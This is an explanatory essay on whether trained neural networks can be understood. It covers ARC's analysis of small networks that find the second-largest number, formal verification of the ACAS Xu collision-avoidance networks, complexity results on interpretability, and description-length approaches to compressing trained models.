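### The network with ten parameters

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a hand-made version with simpler weights that never makes a mistake. If p and q are its two hidden values, each new number x changes them as follows:

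new p = max(0, x − p + q)

new q = max(0, −x − q + p)

The score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p. Suppose the input is 0.5 and then 1.2. Both hidden values start at 0, so after the first number, p is 0.5 and q is 0. After the second number, p is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and q is still 0 because −1.2 + 0.5 is negative. The scores are 0.7 and −0.7, so the network correctly picks the first position.

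The same reasoning covers every input. After the first number, p − q equals x₀, whether x₀ is positive or negative. After the second, p is max(0, x₁ − x₀) and q is max(0, x₀ − x₁), so the first position's score is x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but less convenient sizes. The second position's score minus the first's is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which hidden units are on. The plane of inputs (x₀, x₁) divides into six regions with different values of a₀ and a₁. The network is always right in four of them. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, and there a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer at a line tilted very slightly from the correct one. If a₁ is larger, for instance, the network gets x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0.9998 wrong.

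The tilt also gives the error rate. A slope that differs from 1 by 1/2,048 tilts the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian, which leaves a wedge of errors on each side of the origin. Together they span 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network is wrong on about one in every 2π × 2,048 inputs, or roughly one in 13,000. ARC reports that this is very close to the measured rate.

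### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of its performance that follows from its weights. People usually estimate accuracy by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming that the rest would turn out similarly. ARC's *Competing with sampling* rules out that assumption. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rough argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. If someone then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling would put the average at 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimate may rise only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the structure has yet shown that the results on those inputs are evidence about the others. ARC calls estimates that obey this rule mechanistic but admits that it has no clear definition of the word.

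ARC judges such an estimate partly by whether it comes as close to the true accuracy as sampling would with the same amount of computation. This standard is hard to meet for small networks. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs in under a second and produce an estimate that is typically off by only about 0.2 percentage points. Because a bad method can be right by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of a network, made for instance by adding random noise to its weights.

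ARC uses a different measure for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates it with a logic circuit that has eight on-off inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which makes 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is true three times out of four on random inputs, adds 1 bit but cuts the total to about 107. Checking 22 further details of the wiring shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the output must be TRUE. This reduces the total to 23 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the remaining surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, also measured in bits.

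The ten-parameter network does well on both measures. ARC's estimate needed only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing a₀ and a₁ in the four safe regions, and 22 for their near-equality in the other two. ARC says this plausibly matches the selection done by training, which it did not measure. The count also depends on which alternatives one considers. For example, specifying an OR gate takes 1 bit only if the only alternative is an AND gate.

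### The networks with 32 and 432 parameters

ARC analysed the 32-parameter network in much the same way, but used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. The hand-made network has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps p and q and therefore reverses the answer, so checking half of the regions is enough. For the 32-parameter network, ARC made two estimates that rely on different approximate symmetries, and both roughly match sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but says that this is less clear. It also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

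Checking regions is hopeless for the 432-parameter network. It has 16 hidden units and takes ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of units being on or off. ARC looked instead for hidden units with a recognisable job, and found a pair, units 2 and 4, that together keep the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of the two old values, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the sequence 0.3, 1.1, 0.7 they go through these values:

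| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Three more units build on this pair. One holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest number. The other two hold a similar gap but leave one recent number out of the maximum. This is informative because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC extended the idea into a hand-made network with 22 hidden units that is right 99 per cent of the time.

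But the hand-made network does not explain the trained one. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to hand-made ones. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and ARC does not know how their errors combine. It therefore cannot estimate the 95.3 per cent accuracy in a way that competes with sampling. ARC says that finding such a method would be a major research breakthrough, and has set this as a public challenge.

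### Attempts by readers and later work

Two readers who replied to *AlgZoo* online made some progress. One found a formula that accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the values of four of the hidden units, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest occurred. This reader said the formula was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, because it left out most of the other units and did not show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

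The other reader, Martin Keane, described the whole list of hidden values as following a spiral as the network reads the sequence, with the angle it has reached indicating a position. A shift about a quarter as large separates sequences in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. He was asked in a reply to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. Keane then found that the pattern of active units is quite stable after a large input. With the pattern fixed, the remaining steps reduce to a single table of weights, with a separate table for each pair of positions.

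Keane wasn't sure that he had followed the brief, and his account does not give the network's accuracy. It describes sequences in which every number except the two largest is set to zero, and he had found that the network is always right on those. The network's mistakes must therefore depend on the other eight numbers, which his simplification leaves out.

In May 2026, ARC itself made progress on a different kind of network, one with random weights and no training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating such a network's average output without running it on any input. This is easy in the first layer, because if the inputs follow a bell curve, so does each unit's total. Setting the negative totals to zero then leaves an average of about 0.4 times the standard deviation. In later layers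 the totals are only roughly bell-shaped, so the method also tracks how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve, and passes this description from layer to layer.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, which have 327,680 weights, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC can therefore beat sampling on a random network with hundreds of thousands of parameters but cannot match it on a trained one with 432. The two tasks differ slightly, since ARC estimates the average output of the random network and how often the trained one gives the right answer. But random weights also have no pattern to discover, so the method needs only their overall statistical effect, while training can create particular dependencies that such a summary misses. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that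 the method relies on random weights and would need adapting for trained networks.

There was still no such adaptation by the autumn. ARC opened a public contest to improve its estimates, but the contest was again for random networks, and ARC had announced no solution to the 432-parameter challenge. One of its researchers wrote in an overview that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimate must account for structure. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the group in 2026, thinks explanations very likely exist even for the largest models, which he regards as only quantitatively more complex than other computations. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a less than 50 per cent chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the networks.

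### Whether the standard is too strict

Nobody asks for an estimate of this kind before agreeing that people know the factorial, but the factorial routine would easily meet the requirement. The proof by induction shows, without sampling, that its accuracy is 100 per cent. The faulty version that stores its product in 32 binary digits would also meet the requirement, because its accuracy can be calculated exactly. It is right only up to 12!, so its accuracy on the numbers from 1 to 100 is 12 per cent.

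ARC also asks for less than a proof. If nobody has found a pattern in some part of a calculation, ARC's approach treats that part as random until someone does. For example, 1,000,000! ends in 249,998 zeros, and we can guess that a tenth of the remaining digits are 7s, which makes about 9.6 per cent of all the digits. ARC would accept this estimate, though it could turn out to be wrong. Accepting such estimates also helps with networks. For the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC reports a draft estimate much closer to their true accuracy than the guarantees Gross and colleagues could prove.

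In another respect, ARC's standard is too strict for the question that divides Sullivan from Räz and Beisbart. It requires an account of how a network produces its answers, and Sullivan's climate modeller can do without such an account for the factorial. Charton's one-sentence rule for the greatest common divisor networks covers nearly all of their answers, but it would not count as an explanation by ARC's standard, because Charton inferred it from those answers and not from the networks' weights.

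Meeting the standard would not be enough for human knowledge either, because ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use and says they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An estimate derived from such an explanation could beat sampling even if no one could say what the network does.

The 432-parameter network remains unexplained even if we drop the comparison with sampling and ask only for a rule like Charton's. The definition of the target gives the network's answer for about 20 sequences in 21, but neither ARC nor the readers who replied have a rule for the rest. That definition takes one line, and the parameters fit on a single page when printed in twelve columns. At 32 bits each, they come to less than two kilobytes. If Räz and Beisbart want to blame complexity here, they would have to mean the work needed to reason about all sequences at once,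 not the number of parameters or the description length. That work grows quickly because the network applies the same weights ten times and any hidden unit can switch on or off at each step.

This network may be a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. But few people have worked on it, and there may be a short account of it that no one has found yet. Modular addition networks also looked like unstructured tables of numbers until someone looked for waves in them.

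## An aircraft collision-avoidance network and what can be proved about it

ACAS Xu gives unmanned aircraft turning advice so that they avoid other aircraft. Researchers have trained neural networks for a prototype of it. Each network has about 13,300 parameters, roughly thirty times as many as the one ARC could not explain, yet researchers have proved statements about its outputs for every input in large regions. Unusually, engineers had written out the target function in full as a table before anyone trained a network.

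### The table and the networks that replace it

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

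Engineers divided these quantities into steps and built a table that scores all five advisories for every combination of steps. They computed the scores with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes of an encounter to find the choice with the best expected result. They then removed combinations wherever the scores varied smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller and left 600 million scores for 120 million situations. When a real situation falls between those in the table, the system uses the nearest one.

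The table gives an advisory for every situation, whereas the labels for handwritten digits cover only a tiny share of the possible images. Even so, people know the table more the way they know a telephone directory than the way they know the factorial. Its entries were all computed, though, from a model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties for collisions and needless alerts. Anyone with these and the program could recompute the table, so its size is a poor measure of its description length.

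The table is more than 2 gigabytes and would have to shrink to about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network with about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 megabytes, to reproduce the table's scores. They ran it on all 120 million situations, and its preferred advisory differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of them (about 2.4 million). Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table in more than 6 per cent. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes another replacement, a structure of yes-or-no questions in which different paths can share the same later questions.

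Running the large network took 50 times as long as looking up the table. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one has to run at a time. They compared these with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. At first, near-collisions were 25 per cent more common with the networks. After two changes to the training data, the networks' rate fell to 1.45 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, a difference too small to mean much. The networks also raised fewer alerts than the table, but they reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1 per cent of encounters compared with 2.7 per cent.

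In some encounters the networks avoided a near-collision that the table did not. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the networks' scores varying smoothly between the situations listed in the table. A network that disagrees with the table has copied it inaccurately, but its advice is not necessarily bad, because the table itself is judged by whether it keeps aircraft safe.

### How to check every input

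Running a network on every listed situation leaves out the situations in between, which include nearly all those an aircraft will meet. To cover them too, researchers search for a counterexample to a claim about all inputs. For example, to check that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, they search for an input with an aircraft straight ahead that produces that output. If an exhaustive search finds none, the claim is true.

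As in the digit network, once we fix which hidden units are on (those with a positive total) and which are off, every later quantity is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An exception must then satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method, can find a solution or show that none exists.

A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

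a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, 2 − x)

y = a + b

Take the claim that the output y is never below 1 when x is between 0 and 3. There are four patterns to check:

| Unit a | Unit b | Values of x with this pattern | Output | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 to 2 | (x − 1) + (2 − x) | 1 |
| on | off | 2 to 3 | x − 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 0 to 1 | 2 − x | 1 |
| off | off | none, since x would have to be at most 1 and at least 2 | | |

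No pattern allows an output below 1, so the claim is true for all infinitely many values of x. The claim that y never exceeds 1.5 is false, because when x = 3, b is off and the output is 2. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once.

Each additional unit doubles the number of patterns. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden units in six layers, so there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But a search can skip most of them. In the example, if b is off then x is at least 2, so a must be on, and the search can skip the case where both are off.

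### Reluplex and its ten claims

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made such searches practical for the 45 networks. Its program extends the simplex method, a common way to do linear programming. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be wrong for its total, for example 0.5 when the total is 0, and corrects these errors one at a time. If it has to correct the same unit five times, it splits the search into one case with the unit on and another with it off. Meanwhile, it keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. After splits on about a tenth of the units, this narrowing often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

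Katz and colleagues used the program to test ten claims. These are seven of them:

| Claim | Outcome | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
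| With an aircraft straight ahead and approaching, the answer is never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| With a slower aircraft straight ahead and moving away, the answer is never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| With an aircraft close by and approaching from the left, the answer is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the answer is never a strong turn | undecided for 1 network | |
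| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the answer is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the other three claims, each about a single network. The searches that finished took about ten days of computing in total.

Katz and colleagues responded differently to the two refuted claims. They decided it was acceptable that 35 networks sometimes ranked "clear of conflict" last. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may prefer another turn even if the other aircraft is far away. But the exception to the "weak left" claim was an input on which the network disagreed with the table, so Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network. The usefulness of a proof or refutation depends on the claim, and people have to decide which claims ought to be true.

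People can write sensible claims about ACAS Xu because its inputs are familiar quantities such as distance and speed. For image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels, researchers mostly prove that small changes to a particular image leave the answer the same.

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether an exception exists, for any given network and claim, is an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody has found a fast method of finding solutions, and one that worked here would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

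The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Let p, q and r each be 1 for true or 0 for false. One hidden unit is enough to compute whether at least one of them is true:

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

This equals 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. "Not p" is 1 − p. A puzzle consists of many conditions of this form, such as "p or q or not r". Adding up one expression per condition gives a network whose output equals the number of conditions only if the input meets all of them. A few more units rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A fast way to decide, for any network, whether its output can reach a given number would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

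### Verification in 2026

Programs that check networks have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of them. Three programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and all three proved the claim in 139 queries and refuted it in 47. The queries use the same ten claims, but the first four now apply to all 45 networks, so the set includes the five queries that Reluplex left undecided. At the full 116 seconds per query, the whole set would have taken only six hours, though on newer hardware.

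The best programs avoid much of the case-splitting by using linear bounds, which cover many patterns at once. In the two-unit example, max(0, x − 1) is never less than x − 1, and max(0, 2 − x) is never less than 2 − x. So y is at least (x − 1) + (2 − x) = 1 for every x, and there are no cases to check. If the bounds are too loose to settle a claim, the program splits the problem in two and computes tighter bounds for each part.

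The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition. It had the most trouble with six image classifiers trained to resist small changes. It settled 38 of the 60 queries about these, but the person who proposed this test had deliberately included 18 that the program had already failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. α,β-CROWN settled all 194 queries about a group of networks for computer systems, the largest of which has 37 million parameters. Another 80 queries were about a 275-parameter network that controls a simulated drone. PyRAT, one of the three programs that settled every ACAS Xu query, settled only 8 of these, though it had less than half a minute for each.

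The difficulty also depends on how the network represents the function. One test in the competition uses Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to check. It replaces units that are always on, or always off, in the region of interest with units that switch. For example, a unit that is always on outputs its total t, which equals max(0, t − 5) − max(0, 5 − t) + 5. This longer form uses two units that both switch at t = 5. A checking program may then have to consider extra cases, although no output has changed. The difficulty of proving a claim about a network therefore does not show that the learned function is complex.

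The word "proof" also needs some qualification. Many checking methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer on an aircraft would round its numbers. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues said did not guarantee correct results. Checking programs can have bugs too. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 answers from one of the stronger programs, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid exception.

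A user can confirm an exception by running the network, but has to trust the program when it reports that there are none. Duede and Davey would count such a result as mathematical knowledge if people understand the program they rely on. That condition may be harder to meet for Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, because its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every program to produce a proof that others can check, so that it would matter less who or what wrote the program.

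Even a correct proof about an ACAS Xu network alone would not show that aircraft stay apart, because each advisory affects the inputs that determine the next one. Sasaki et al. report on a separate competition for claims about a network together with the system it controls in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*.

### What the hardness results show

Verification programs settled the ACAS Xu queries even though the general problem is NP-complete. The 2026 competition also included 100 logical puzzles, each with up to 100 unknowns, turned into networks much as in Katz and colleagues' proof. A puzzle with 100 unknowns has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, but Vibecheck and NeuralSAT both solved all 100 puzzles.

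Other researchers have proved hardness results about explaining a model's answers. Pablo Barceló and colleagues, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), compared decision trees, classifiers that use a single weighted sum, and neural networks. The inputs are all on or off, like black-and-white pixels, and the answer is yes or no. They asked how hard it is to answer three questions about each type of model:

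| Question | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to flip to change this answer? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees this answer, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | easy | probably harder than NP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of setting the rest give a yes? | easy | at least as hard as NP-complete | at least as hard as NP-complete |

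"Easy" means the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the model's size. For a weighted sum, we can find the smallest number of flips that changes the answer by sorting the inputs by how far each flip would move the sum towards the other answer, then flipping them in that order, largest first, until the answer changes. This method can fail for a network, because the effect of one flip can depend on all the others.

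The table gives some support to the common view that networks are harder to understand than weighted sums and decision trees, because networks are not easier on any of the questions. But weighted sums and decision trees each have a hard question of their own, although people often call both transparent. So a model's transparency depends partly on what someone wants to know about it.

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz compared explanations of a single answer with explanations of a whole model. One kind of explanation is a set of inputs that determines the answer. For a single image, this could be a few dozen pixels whose current values guarantee the answer 7. For the whole model, the set must determine the answer for every image, so it can leave out only pixels that never affect the answer.

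For weighted sums, finding such a set is harder for the whole model than for one answer. A pixel with a tiny weight matters only if the other pixels can bring the sum very close to the dividing line, and checking this may require searching a huge number of combinations. For networks and decision trees, however, Bassan and colleagues found that explaining one answer this way is harder than explaining the whole model. They rely on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which means that NP-complete problems have no fast general method.

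To explain how a network works, researchers look for circuits, which are parts of the network that produce some behaviour on their own. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham show that many versions of this search are intractable in general. Several remain intractable even if certain features of the network or circuit are small, or if an approximate answer would do. Some less ambitious searches are tractable.

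All these theorems are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, any method that always gives the right answer must be slow on some networks, but those could be networks that someone built from logical puzzles and that training would never produce. The theorems also describe how the work grows as networks get larger, so they cannot show that a question about one particular network is hard. Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric method in their addition network even though no known method can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network. Worst-case hardness therefore cannot account for ARC's failure to explain its 432-parameter network.

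Some questions about very large factorials are also hard, so the existence of hard questions does not distinguish learned functions from the factorial. The theorems show that having all of a network's parameters does not guarantee a practical way to answer every question about it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can have all the parameters and still be unable to discover some of the network's behaviour.

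### Knowing a property without knowing a rule

People know that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is a certain distance straight ahead and approaching fast. This fact covers infinitely many inputs, as does the fact that n! is even for every n greater than 1. People can therefore predict one aspect of a complex learned function with as much confidence as they have in the programs used to check it.

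The fact about the factorial follows from its definition in one step, since every factorial after 1! has 2 as a factor, whereas the fact about the networks came from a search through thousands of cases. Unlike the shorter proofs about networks that pick the largest number, the search used no account of how the networks choose an advisory. Nobody has a short rule that gives the ten outcomes or would settle an eleventh claim without another search.

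The proved claims also do not determine most of the function. A program that always output "strong left" would satisfy both claims about an aircraft straight ahead, but it would be useless on an aircraft. Further claims would rule that program out, but many other programs would still satisfy them all. The parameters and the table each specify an advisory for every situation, but both are too long for a person to learn.

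## Large image and language models: whether a short description exists

The ACAS Xu table is much longer than the flight model and penalties from which engineers computed it. Similarly, large image and language models have millions or billions of parameters, but the code that trains them is short. Their functions may look complex only when written out as a list of parameters. That was true of the networks for greatest common divisors, where one sentence could almost replace the list.

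### The training code and its result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording explain why they find a trained network harder to understand than its training code. They believe people have so far meaningfully understood only things they can describe compactly, and they doubt that a network with human-level skill at many tasks has such a description.

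There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. In Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position, and any short list of rules leaves out many others that would still improve a player's game. Ruling out possibilities doesn't help much either. On a rough count of 800 moves with 100 options each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and eliminating half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

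They attribute the difficulty in image recognition to the world itself. Most adults know that a balloon may be rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a person has to learn each one. A model that recognises thousands of kinds of object needs a lot of such information.

That explanation does not work for Go, whose rules contain no such peculiarities. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became stronger than any human without studying human games. Its makers supplied only the rules and a training algorithm, both simple to describe, and the result was a large network. The rules, the training code and the starting value of the random number generator would describe that network exactly, provided the computer did every calculation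 in the same order. AlphaZero's network therefore has a short description, but anyone who wanted to produce the network from that description would have to repeat the whole training run.

Training code does not provide a short description of an image classifier, because the code also needs the training images. The digit network's training set contains 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, or about 47 megabytes at one byte per pixel. The network's 79,510 parameters take up about 0.3 megabytes at four bytes each, so the code and data together are about 150 times as long as the parameters. Ordinary file compression shrinks the images to about 10 megabytes, which is still about 30 times the size of the parameters.

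### Description length and its limits

The description length of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed programming language, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. A description of a learned function can leave out anything that does not affect the answers, such as the order of the digit network's 100 hidden units. Omitting that order saves log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits out of about 2.5 million.

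Changing the language changes K by at most the length of an interpreter for the other language, but that can be enough to determine whether a single object has a short description. For example, someone could invent a language in which one letter stands for the entire digit network. A claim about the description length of one network therefore makes sense only if people choose the language before they look at the network, and even then small differences in length mean little.

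Most strings, like most assignments of digits to images, have no short description. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. But training does not pick parameters at random, so we cannot infer from this whether a trained network has a short description.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings, shortest first, and prints the first one whose description length is more than a million bits. The second program consists of the first, a few extra lines and the number 1,000,000. If it is shorter than a million bits, it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, we can replace the million with a much larger number, which adds only a few digits to the program.

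Trying every shorter program in turn doesn't work either, because some of them never stop and no general method can identify all of those. For the same reason, no program computes every value of the Busy Beaver function.

Gregory Chaitin proved a related result about individual strings. For any consistent set of axioms, there is a number L such that nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular string has a description length above L. The argument is similar, but the second program searches through proofs. L is roughly the length of that program, which is far less than 2.5 million bits for the standard axioms of set theory. If Räz and Beisbart mean description length when they call a learned function "extremely complex", they may be right about the digit network, but nobody could prove that it needs anything close to 2.5 million bits.

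K also ignores how long a program runs, which is why AlphaZero's network counts as simple. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which limits the computation available. Roughly, epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of some data within that limit. By this measure, a computer can extract a great deal of structure from a game with very short rules.

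### How far researchers have compressed networks

Nobody can compute the shortest description in general, but any description that works sets an upper limit on its length. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) imagines a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the 60,000 MNIST training images. Only Alice has the labels. If she treats the ten digits as equally likely, she needs 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199,000 bits, to send the labels. Sending a trained network that predicts them would take more than 8.6 million bits for the parameters alone.

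Alice can send the labels in far fewer bits without sending any parameters. She and Bob start with the same untrained network. She sends the first few labels, and both train their networks on them. She then uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels, both train again on everything sent so far, and they repeat this for the remaining labels. A label that the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 3.3 bits if p is 0.1 and 0.014 bits if p is 0.99. This method, called prequential coding, needed 4,100 bits for all the labels. The network classified 99.5 per cent of the test images correctly.

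Bob ends up with every label, so he can train the final network himself. The 4,100 bits therefore cover both the labels and the network, as long as Bob already has the images and the training code. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Blier and Ollivier needed 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 bits when every label is treated as equally likely. Labels assigned at random cannot be compressed, even though a large network can memorise them.

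All the bits in a prequential message encode labels, so it is not obvious how many of them describe the network. A common estimate is the length of the message minus the bits the labels would take if Bob already had the finished network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that this difference is, on average, an upper limit on the description length of the parameters for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They measure that length with a code based on how often the training procedure would produce each network. Like Blier and Ollivier, they assume that Bob already has the images, so the result does not apply to someone who has never seen a digit.

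Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to describe a trained model without including its training data. They train one model, the teacher, on real text and use it to train a second model, the student. At each step the student generates a numbered series of candidate texts. A selection rule based on the teacher's probabilities picks one, and the student trains on it. Alice sends Bob only the number of the chosen text. Bob starts with the same untrained student and has the same random numbers, so he can generate that text and repeat the training step.

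The number takes few bits when the teacher and student make similar predictions. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin. Prequential coding always takes one bit per toss, because it reproduces the exact sequence. Requential coding takes almost no bits once the student gives heads a probability of one half, because it can use any typical sequence of tosses.

Qiu and colleagues encoded language models trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter in about 1 bit per parameter, while the best methods of rounding the parameters need up to 4. The number of bits per parameter fell as the models grew. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach a given accuracy, although they had up to a hundred times as many parameters.

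These results suggest that much of the information in a parameter list has little to do with how well the model predicts text. But a billion parameters at 1 bit each still take up 125 megabytes, equivalent to about 60,000 pages of plain text. The code also exactly reproduces only the student, which approximates the teacher. Qiu and colleagues calculated the code lengths without sending the messages, because choosing the texts can take impractically long.

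More data can also favour a more complex function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the function that minimises

description length + N × extra bits per label

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits come from inaccurate predictions. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits and costs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a complicated rule takes 5,000 bits and costs 0.1. The simple rule gives the smaller total up to N = 12,250, and the complicated one does after that. Marty and colleagues tested this idea on coloured digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the label. As the amount of data changed, their networks relied on different features in the way the theory predicts. If large models behave similarly, some of their complexity comes from the huge amount of data used to train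 them.

### Predicting the result of training

With either code, Bob has to repeat the training to get the network. People usually cannot predict the result, even with the code, the data and every setting. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that this is because training is a complex dynamical system, like the weather or an ecosystem.

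One reason is that the result can depend heavily on how the modeller chooses the starting weights. In one experiment, a network learned successfully with one method of choosing them but learned nothing useful with another. Training also involves feedback, because the adjustment to each weight depends on all the other weights, and each adjustment changes the later ones. The result is also sensitive to the training data. In another experiment, an invisible change to one training image changed the network's answers for 16 of 30 test images.

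Stein and Raidl doubt, in a footnote, that description length is the right kind of complexity for studying this. One of their own examples supports the doubt by showing that a process can have a very short description and still be hard to predict without running it. The rule "replace x with 4x(1 − x)" is as short as the definition of the factorial, but applying it ten times gives about 0.530 if you start with 0.51 and about 0.996 if you start with 0.52.

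Stein and Raidl's argument is about the training process, whereas Räz and Beisbart's claim is about the learned function. An unpredictable process can still produce a simple function. For example, networks trained to add modulo 113 from different starting values used mostly different frequencies, but they all computed the same sums. Stein and Raidl's argument explains why nobody can work out the learned function by reading the training code, but it does not show that the function has no short description.

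### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld explains understanding in terms of compression. On his account, a person understands something if they have a "representational kernel" and can use it to generate the information they need. For the factorial, the kernel could be the two clauses of the definition, which someone who understands factorials can use to work out 6! or to show that 100! ends in 24 zeros.

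The blog post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* discusses an objection to equating understanding with compression. The objection is that if understanding a network meant having a shorter description of it, a zip file of its weights would count as understanding, even though it explains nothing.

The post says that zip compresses weights remarkably well, which is doubtful. A commenter points out that weights roughly follow a bell curve and that the usual number format wastes space on such numbers. That format uses 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the rough size and 23 for the remaining digits. The sign and the remaining digits look random, so only the eight bits for size can shrink much. They shrink to between two and three bits on average, which makes the file about a sixth smaller. Untrained random numbers from a bell curve would shrink just as much.

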